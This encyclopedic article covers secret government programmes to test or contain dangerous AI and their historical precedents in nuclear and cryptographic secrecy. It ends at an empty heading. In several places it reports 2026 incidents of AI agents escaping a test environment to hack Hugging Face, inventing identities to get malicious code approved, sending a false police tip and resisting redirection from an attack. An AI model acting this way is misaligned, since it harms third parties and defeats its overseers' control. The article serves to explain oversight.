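# Secret government programmes to study or contain dangerous AI: precedents, present practice and oversight

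## What these programmes are, and how secrecy and oversight work

Secret government programmes on dangerous artificial intelligence are efforts by military, intelligence or nuclear-weapons bodies, largely hidden from the public, to use, test, restrict or contain AI models that officials think could do serious harm. The models are mostly commercial. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and security agencies buy from these companies, test their models and sometimes act almost as regulators. The rules on who may know about an AI test, and who may inspect it, come largely from earlier secret government work on nuclear weapons, codebreaking and germs.

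### What was public by December 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports, citing two sources of the news site Axios, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. It also reports that Britain's intelligence services had access to the model through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and publishes many of its results.

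No government has confirmed that it is holding an out-of-control AI for study, and the incidents that came to light in 2026 do not point to one. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the White House was "monitoring" the matter, but it was the two companies and independent researchers who later explained what had happened. Later entries in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) are similar. Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the evaluator Transluce reported apparent hacking attempts on a Canadian government site.

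UK AISI is the nearest example of a state body studying such behaviour. In August, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reported that the institute had run 122 cybersecurity challenges and found that, in 10 of the runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst run, an agent invented several identities to get malicious code approved for a public software project. But the institute published the result, and it had deliberately given the models internet access and lowered their safeguards, so nothing had escaped.

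Officials have sometimes blamed AI for events on thin evidence. On 16 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed expert's theory that advanced AI was causing a run of failures in air travel and banking by overwhelming older technology. He offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), and the inquiry into the largest failure was examining a router installation. The next day the NSA's classified network went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traced the outage to urgent repairs of flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. AI had helped people find the flaws, which is different from attacking the network. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", and outsiders cannot reconcile the two accounts.

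American law permits programmes whose existence is secret, so official silence is weak evidence either way. But to keep an escaped system, an agency would need its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Unless the agency had built or stolen the model, somebody at the company that developed it would know.

### Four activities that are easily confused

Agencies build and buy AI for their ordinary intelligence work. The NSA wants it to help analysts search very large stores of data, and the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has promised that a person will always check the output for compliance with the law (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). Even a model that follows every instruction can do harm if the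 agency uses it against the wrong people. For that reason, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

Testing a model for dangers is a different job, in which testers try to find out whether it could, say, break into a power company's network. AI companies lend them versions with weaker safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's small civilian testing centre, had run more than 40 such evaluations by the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements allow tests in classified environments. A presidential order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced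 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gives the NSA a central part in this testing.

A government or a company may also restrict who can have a model, with or without a test. Anthropic chose to do this with Mythos. The June order disclaims any mandatory licence for new models, but ten days later the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both off for all customers. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the sequence. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), which shows that a restriction can take a model away from the people whose job is to study it.

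Governments also respond after loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. So far the American government has mostly told companies to repair the damage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had instructed Anthropic to help the bodies its agents had affected, after some of those agents filed incomplete visa applications on a State Department website (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Clayton heads a task force that is considering whether to legally require companies to report such incidents. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed deep flaws in both the laboratories' security and AI regulation.

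The NSA's use of Mythos to look for software flaws is not evidence that the agency could contain an escaped model, and a signed testing agreement gives an agency no power to seize a model.

### Two kinds of danger

A model can be dangerous because of what its users do with it, as when someone asks for a working attack on a hospital's computers and gets one. It can also be dangerous because of what it does unprompted, while its user wants something else. In the British tests, the second danger appeared during a test for the first. The testers had asked the model to break into a simulated network and fetch a piece of data, but they had not asked it to deceive real software developers. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's review found it "very difficult" to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even after the company had told the model that it was dealing with real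 people.

A government can guard against bad users by keeping the model in trusted hands, but this does little against unprompted behaviour. In both the OpenAI and the British cases, the people running the model were authorised to run it. Containing the system itself helps against unprompted behaviour, by limiting the networks, accounts and tools it can reach and having someone watch it. The June order classes a model as a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability alone. Hacking ability makes both dangers worse, but a score for it would not measure a model's tendency to use that ability unasked.

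The threshold for calling an incident "loss of control" is open to dispute. A United Nations scientific panel on AI, in its first report in September 2026, reserved the term for situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies it to the July intrusion into Hugging Face, in which, he says, the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on the 19th. Whether that meets the panel's definition depends on whether failing to notice a system counts as being unable to stop it, as it probably does for anyone affected.

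### Levels, compartments and special access programmes

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classified information in the United States, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for confidential, "serious damage" for secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who classify information are also the first to apply that rule.

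A clearance is an agency's judgement that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level, made after investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and conduct. To read a particular document, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know its contents for a specific task. Whoever holds the document decides whether the person has that need.

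Compartments enforce the need to know by limiting access to a list of named people. Intelligence agencies treat information about sources and methods as sensitive compartmented information, which they split into compartments, often with code words. An official must admit each reader individually, usually with a briefing and another signature. Two analysts with the same top secret clearance can sit at neighbouring desks for years and know nothing about each other's work. This limits what one spy or careless employee can give away, but it also limits the number of people who could notice a mistake.

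A special access programme applies the same idea to a whole project, with stricter access rules than its classification level normally requires. Only a few senior officials can create one, and they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. The Defense Department publicly acknowledges some of these programmes and keeps the existence of others secret. It ordinarily reports on them to the congressional defence committees each year. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary of defence can waive that report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

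This system fits commercial AI awkwardly. The 2009 order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a model that a company built with its own money does not become classified just because it is dangerous. The government can classify its own part of a test, meaning the questions, the scores and any flaws that the model found in a government network. The company's part stays hidden as a trade secret. American freedom-of-information law exempts both classified information and trade secrets, so an entirely unclassified test may be as closed to the public as a top secret one.

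### What the overseers can and cannot see

Members of Congress get access to classified information through their office and committee seats, without clearances, while their staff go through the usual investigation. The National Security Act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities and significant failures. The committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold money. But the duty to inform them is qualified for exceptionally sensitive matters, and a committee can ask only about things it suspects exist.

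Members also cannot freely pass on what they learn. Most of what the public knows about the use of Mythos on classified systems began with a remark by Senator Mark Warner at a banking committee hearing in June. He said, citing the NSA's director, that the model had broken into almost all of those systems within hours. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. No public document shows whether Mythos broke into the systems or only found vulnerabilities in them.

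The "Gang of Eight" consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may notify only these eight members of a covert action. The law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Testing an AI model in Maryland does not meet that definition, so the statute gives no basis for telling only the eight about it, although administrations have used the same small briefings for other sensitive programmes. Using an AI model to sabotage a foreign network might be covert action. If the military did it, however, it would probably count as traditional military activity under a 2018 law on clandestine operations in cyberspace, and notice would go to the armed services committees instead.

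Inspectors general work inside the agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can demand records and question employees, and are the overseers most likely to see inside a compartment. When an intelligence employee reports a serious abuse to the inspector general, the inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An employee who thought a secret AI test was getting out of control could use this process. Its weakness is that inspectors general depend on the executive. The secretary of defence and the director of national intelligence can halt an inquiry on national security grounds if they tell Congress why, and the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without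 giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the statute requires.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of federal judges who rule in secret on government requests for surveillance. They see what the government files and usually hear no opposing side. If the NSA wanted to run an AI model over intercepted messages in a way that changed the court-approved rules for handling them, the judges would have to consider it, but they have no say over tests of a model's hacking ability.

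The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body with five seats, can read classified files and publish reports on them. Its remit covers only measures against terrorism, so it excludes most AI testing. In January 2025 the president removed three of the board's members, leaving only one, too few for a quorum.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament and oversees MI5, MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it can examine an operation if the prime minister agrees that the operation is over and of significant national interest. Otherwise it needs a request from the prime minister or information that the agencies volunteer. Ministers can withhold material from the committee, the prime minister can cut passages from its reports, and it has no control over budgets. UK AISI is part of the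 science and technology department, so the committee could oversee it only if a written agreement with the prime minister covered its work. Britain publishes a good deal about dangerous models, but its legislators have weaker rights than American legislators have on paper.

### Five questions to ask of any programme

A bomb laboratory of 1943 and an AI test of 2026 have little in common technically. Five questions allow a comparison all the same.

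- Who decides that it is dangerous? It may be the maker, an independent examiner or an agency that wants the thing for itself. Under the June order the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the NSA is also a customer for them.
- Who may know? This concerns the existence of the programme as well as its results, and it includes the people at risk if it fails.
- Who can inspect it from outside? An outsider here is someone who does not answer to the programme's managers. Being able to read the files is one power and being able to stop the work is another, and many overseers have only the former.
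- What happens if it escapes or is stolen? A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice and can never get the copy back. An escaped system may be running on computers that belong to somebody else, perhaps in another country.
- Who may use what is learned? A test that reveals how to break into a system is useful for repairing it and for attacking it, and the NSA does both kinds of work. In December 2026, after AI companies had disclosed new findings about weaknesses in encryption, the agency told operators of national security systems to strengthen their defences, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. The companies had found the weaknesses and chosen to disclose them. When an agency finds one in a classified test, the choice between repair and attack is its own, and the public may never learn that there was one.

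## Nuclear weapons and cryptography: secrecy imposed on dangerous knowledge, 1942 to 1982

American officials worked out most of their methods for keeping dangerous technology secret during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and that some people now propose as a model for AI. After the war Congress wrote those methods into law, parts of which covered ideas that private citizens had thought of themselves. In the late 1970s the government used such powers against a magazine, a professor and the inventors of a radio scrambler.

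### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, operators turned dials to keep a needle in range without knowing that their machines separated uranium. Everyone who entered a site needed a pass and a reason to be there, and the project campaigned against "loose talk", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. The scientists disliked the limits on sharing information, which could keep one group from learning that another had already solved its problem. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted on weekly scientific colloquia, so the site with the most sensitive secrets was fairly open internally.

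Congress paid about $2 billion for the work, mostly without knowing what it was buying. A memorandum by the under secretary of war (Patterson, 1945) lists what his department had told legislators. The secretary, Henry Stimson, had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders about a year earlier. The money came from funds for the Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production". When the department needed more, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number of legislators who knew at seven or eight. Speaker Sam Rayburn once caught one of them talking to a reporter, and told the reporter that a good American would not print the story.

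In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state, but he stopped when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. Nobody told him about the bomb during his 82 days as vice-president. Stimson mentioned a new explosive to him on the evening he became president, 12 April 1945, and briefed him properly on 25 April with General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project. That was less than four months before Hiroshima. An earlier vice-president, Henry Wallace, had known about the project from the start. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, records him at a meeting of the project's Top Policy Group in December 1941. Who knew depended much more on whom President Roosevelt trusted than on the office a person held.

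There was a good case for this secrecy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* argues that it freed Groves's decisions from normal peacetime politics, which let him gamble on several untried industrial processes at once. The Allies also feared that Germany would get a bomb first. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), that fear ended in 1944, when an intelligence mission found the Germans far behind. By then hardly anyone outside the project knew enough to ask whether the original reason for haste still held. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, did ask, and he left Los Alamos at the end of the year.

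Secrecy in the Manhattan Project worked less well than the people in charge believed. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, takes its count from the project's declassified history of its security work. Officials writing the internal history in 1944 still thought they had stopped spies from passing on anything substantial (Aftergood 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The Federation's page also traces the compartmentalisation, hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress of later secret programmes back to the project.

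Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British team. The Americans had accepted a British assurance that he was reliable. Restricting scientists to the information they needed for their work could not stop him, because he worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. American codebreakers found evidence of his spying in old Soviet cables that year, and he confessed in January 1950. Fuchs had taken nothing that anyone would miss, so the laboratory had gone more than four years without noticing the theft.

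### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this released enough heat to ignite the air next to it, the reaction could spread around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons it would not. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), by the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Emil Konopinski had shown that it could not happen, and Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on the end of the world.

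Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946. This was a year after the test, and the text may not match exactly the reasoning that had satisfied people beforehand. They compared two rates. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The gain per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

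½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, Q is the energy from one reaction, and ⟨σv⟩ is an average of the nuclei's relative speed multiplied by their cross-section, the effective target that one presents to another. Nobody had measured the cross-section, so the authors assumed 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which is about the full size of the nuclei. That amounts to assuming that any two nuclei that touch will fuse. For Q they took 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), near the top of what such a reaction could release. The gain then comes to 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, with the temperature T also expressed in MeV.

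Hot nuclei lose energy by colliding with electrons, which radiate it when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. For each temperature of the nuclei, the paper calculates how hot the electrons would be when they radiated energy as fast as they received it. It then divides the energy loss by the energy gain and calls the result the safety factor. As long as this stays above 1, the air cools and the fire goes out.

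The ratio of energy lost to energy gained was very large at low temperatures but fell as the air got hotter. It reached its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. At that point each nucleus would gain roughly 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose about 2.1. The paper acknowledged that the decline was disquieting.

Their second argument was that no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The fast particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres before they stop, so a smaller hot region would lose much of its energy. Heating a ball of air of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of around 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, and at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of about 100 million. Inside Science's *The Fear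 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that a self-propagating reaction was unlikely at any temperature.

The authors worked carefully, choosing a dangerous value wherever they didn't know a number, so an error in the cross-section would probably mean that the real safety margin was wider than they calculated. The weak point was their simple model of how the fire would spread. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that they left open a "distant" chance of a more complicated kind of burning and asked for further work.

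LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. The often-quoted figure of three in a million comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test at any higher risk, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent asked Bethe about this in 2000, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe was probably right about the physics, but Kent infers that Compton did regard a risk of that size to everyone on Earth as the most that was acceptable. No one outside the project had a chance to disagree. The people judging the danger were also building the bomb, and they had a deadline. If the test had been delayed, Truman would have started his talks with Stalin at Potsdam without knowing whether he had the weapon.

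Other questions about the planet's safety stayed secret for much longer. In the Los Alamos report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air. Reviewers did not mark the report unclassified until 2024.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020) gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

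The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, and about 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses readily with the deuterium. The designers had treated the other isotope, lithium-7, as inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

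This reaction makes tritium (³H) without using up the neutron. The bomb therefore produced much more fusion than its designers had planned for, and the fusion released fast neutrons that split the uranium around the fuel. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes 10 of the 15 megatons to that uranium. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that another bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, reached 11 megatons, about three times its predicted yield.

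Radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap atoll about five hours after the explosion. Some people took it for snow, and children played in it. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) estimates that 665 islanders received too much radiation. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its 23 crew members died.

In *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) dispute the usual explanation that the miscalculated yield caused the disaster. They worked for Los Alamos and a Defense Department agency, so they were writing about their own institutions' past, but they cite documents. A message of 18 February 1954 to the test's scientific leaders gave 15 megatons as a possible yield, though not the expected one. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a smaller explosion would still have contaminated the islands, because the height and shape of the cloud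 depend only weakly on the yield. A 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size.

If they are right, the worse mistake was to leave people on Rongelap. In 1952, before the first large thermonuclear test, Mike, a similar task force had moved the inhabitants of the nearest atoll onto a ship. In 1954 the official danger area ended just west of the waters where the Rongelap people fished. The area's main purpose was to keep foreigners from learning the yields, and it did little for radiation safety. Afterwards Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the wind. The task force told the commission's headquarters that the winds had differed only slightly from the forecast, and its weather officers complained privately that Strauss had made them look bad.

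The commission could not keep the bomb's design secret from the people it had exposed to fallout. Japanese scientists analysed the ash on the fishing boat and published their results. Rotblat, by then in London, used those results to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come from ordinary uranium.

### What outside reviewers might have caught

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo to show why a very low estimate of risk deserves suspicion. An expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe X is really giving the chance of X on the condition that the argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

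P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues class the Bravo test as a failure of the model, because Los Alamos understood the relevant physics but left a reaction out of its description of the bomb.

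They recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to prove that the danger is real. A red team for Bravo might have asked whether anyone had measured how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons. It might equally have missed the problem, since the few people with clearances had trained together and shared many assumptions. Openness doesn't guarantee that errors are found quickly either. Two outsiders could find a gap in an American particle collider's safety argument only because it was published, but they noticed the gap after the collider had run for five years.

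An outsider with no knowledge of weapons physics could have asked why people were still living downwind, and this question might have done more good. Outsiders could give such advice despite the secrecy. In September 1952 the organisers of the Mike test met oceanographers from the Scripps Institution and engineers from Harvard to ask whether the explosion could cause an underwater landslide and a tsunami. The visitors thought it unlikely but possible, and those at the meeting recommended precautions. However, the organisers had chosen to seek this advice, and nobody outside the programme could have required them to do so.

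### "Born secret" information and the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a category called restricted data, which it defined as all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely release. Most secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret".

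Supporters of the rule argue that a bomb design is equally dangerous whoever works it out, and that an official might classify it too late. But a private person may not know which information is restricted, and the agency that sets the limits can't fully explain them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies into nuclear power and required the commission to keep reviewing what it could release. It kept the basic rule and let the government ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

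The 1946 act improved oversight by setting up a joint committee of 18 members of Congress and requiring the commission to keep them "fully and currently informed". Later laws on the intelligence agencies repeat this phrase. But legislators who know about a programme may want to expand it, and leading members of this committee pressed hard for the hydrogen bomb.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present feared that it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and suggested that the United States invite other countries to renounce it too. The committee also wanted the government to declassify enough information to explain its policy to the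 public. President Truman decided against the committee's advice in January 1950, and the public could not read that advice until the 1970s.

Kunkle and Ristvet think both camps were right, because they were arguing about different things. The advisers saw no military use for bombs of tens of megatons, and such bombs did soon fall out of favour. Their opponents wanted fusion technology, which became part of most later designs. An open debate might have separated the two questions. The advisers had full access to the secrets and considerable independence, but they could only advise.

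### Experiments on people

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, to set safe limits for workers. The first patient, Ebb Cade, was a construction worker at Oak Ridge who had broken several bones in a car accident. The doctors did not expect the injections to help any of the patients, and with one exception the records suggest that nobody told them what was happening.

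The existence of plutonium was a military secret until the government disclosed it in August 1945, and this may explain the early silence. But in April 1947 a commission official instructed staff to keep documents on human experiments classified if they might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994, after a newspaper in Albuquerque had identified some of the patients. In its October 1995 report, the committee counted about 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used so little radioactive material that they probably did no physical harm. In other cases, researchers had wronged people by using them without their knowledge or consent, and officials had kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability. The committee recommended apologies and compensation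 for people from whom the government had hidden the facts for those reasons. It did not endorse every accusation, and found no evidence, for example, that the United States had deliberately exposed the Marshall Islanders to study them.

The committee also accepted that some of the secrecy had served national security. In December 1949 operators at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine so that the air force could practise detecting Soviet plants from a distance. Publishing the test would have revealed to the Soviet Union what the Americans were looking for. The people living downwind learned about the release in 1986.

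Secrecy even weakened the rules meant to protect people. In February 1953 the secretary of defence, Charles Wilson, issued a memorandum requiring written consent from volunteers in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, following the principles of the Nuremberg Code. His department classified the memorandum top secret, and many of the researchers it applied to never saw it.

### The *Progressive* case

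The government has gone to court only once to stop a publication as born secret. Early in 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training. Morland had read encyclopaedias and official publications, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who worked on the subject, but had never had access to classified documents. He wanted to show that secrecy excluded citizens from decisions on weapons but did not keep the knowledge from anyone able to build them.

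The government argued that Morland's article could save another country years of work, and Bethe, who disliked the arms race as much as Morland did, gave evidence for the government. In March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict the magazine's freedom for a while. When the possible harms are that unequal, a judge can block publication without being sure that the danger is real.

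The government's claim was hard to test because much of the evidence was secret. The editors could not read it, and their lawyers could see it only if they accepted clearances and promised not to discuss it with their clients. In May a researcher found a report on bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so it remains in force.

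It's hard to say whether the article did any damage. Bethe's worry was reasonable, but someone who knows the principle of a hydrogen bomb still needs the materials, the factories and a working fission bomb to set it off. The court fight also brought the article far more readers than the magazine usually had.

### The NSA and public cryptography

Cryptography was almost entirely a government subject until the 1970s, when banks and computer companies began to need ciphers of their own. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM offered one, and the bureau had the NSA evaluate it. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in 1977.

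Critics of DES objected first to the length of its key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. A DES key has 56 binary digits, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys. An earlier IBM design used 128 digits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University imagined a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, that could test every DES key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost around $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. Critics also distrusted the tables that scramble the message inside the cipher. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and a hidden weakness might have let the NSA read any message encrypted with DES.

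The Senate intelligence committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design. Later evidence supports this. In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method of attack that broke several similar ciphers but worked poorly on DES. Don Coppersmith of IBM then explained that his team had known the method in 1974, had built the tables to resist it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA.

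The critics were right about the key. An internal NSA history shows that the agency had wanted 48 binary digits and settled for 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA wanted ciphers in general use to be weak for its work breaking foreign ciphers, but strong for its work advising on American ones. It still did both jobs in December 2026, when companies disclosed new weaknesses in encryption.

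In 1976, Diffie and Hellman published a method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ had worked out the main ideas between 1970 and 1974, only a few years ahead of the public researchers, but GCHQ kept them secret until 1997.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its members might break arms-export law by presenting papers on cryptography at meetings with foreigners present. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and the Senate committee agreed. The letter still led researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop mailing out a paper on a new cipher for several months while lawyers considered the matter. At a conference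 that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself because he had a permanent job and they did not. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing such ideas would be unconstitutional.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a firmer power. Defence agencies may inspect patent applications, and if one of them decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The act covers even inventions made without government funding. Inventors can appeal against the order and claim compensation, but those who break it can go to prison for two years.

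In April 1978 the government issued two secrecy orders at the NSA's request. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other covered a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band radio by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. Davida's university protested, and the government lifted his order in June. Nicolai's group went to the press, but its order stayed in place until October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later described the Davida order as a mistake by his staff. He defended the other as an honest attempt to maintain a limit that public researchers had already passed. The government lifted both orders because the two men could complain in public, which the orders had discouraged.

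Inman still had a serious argument that if foreign governments read good research on ciphers, they would stop using weak ones, and the United States would lose intelligence it could not easily replace. A published attack might also expose a weakness in an American military system. The NSA could not give examples without causing the damage it feared. The researchers answered that banks, companies and ordinary people needed ciphers that independent experts had tried to break, and that foreigners could work out the same mathematics themselves.

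Inman first considered asking Congress for legal control over cryptographic research, but he agreed to try for a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought NSA officials and academics together in a study group. In February 1981 the group proposed that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, an advisory committee with clearances would hear disputes, and authors would remain free to publish whatever the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would lead people to avoid subjects the agency disliked. Some researchers took part, others refused, and the NSA seldom asked for changes.

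In January 1982 Inman, by then at the CIA, warned a meeting of scientists that Congress would impose something harsher if they did not accept similar reviews in other fields. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, responded that September. The panel had received classified briefings on Soviet efforts to acquire American technology and concluded that universities accounted for very little of the loss. It advised the government to leave most academic research open and restrict only a few narrow areas with direct military uses.

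## Secret intelligence programmes and the oversight built around them, 1973 to 2014

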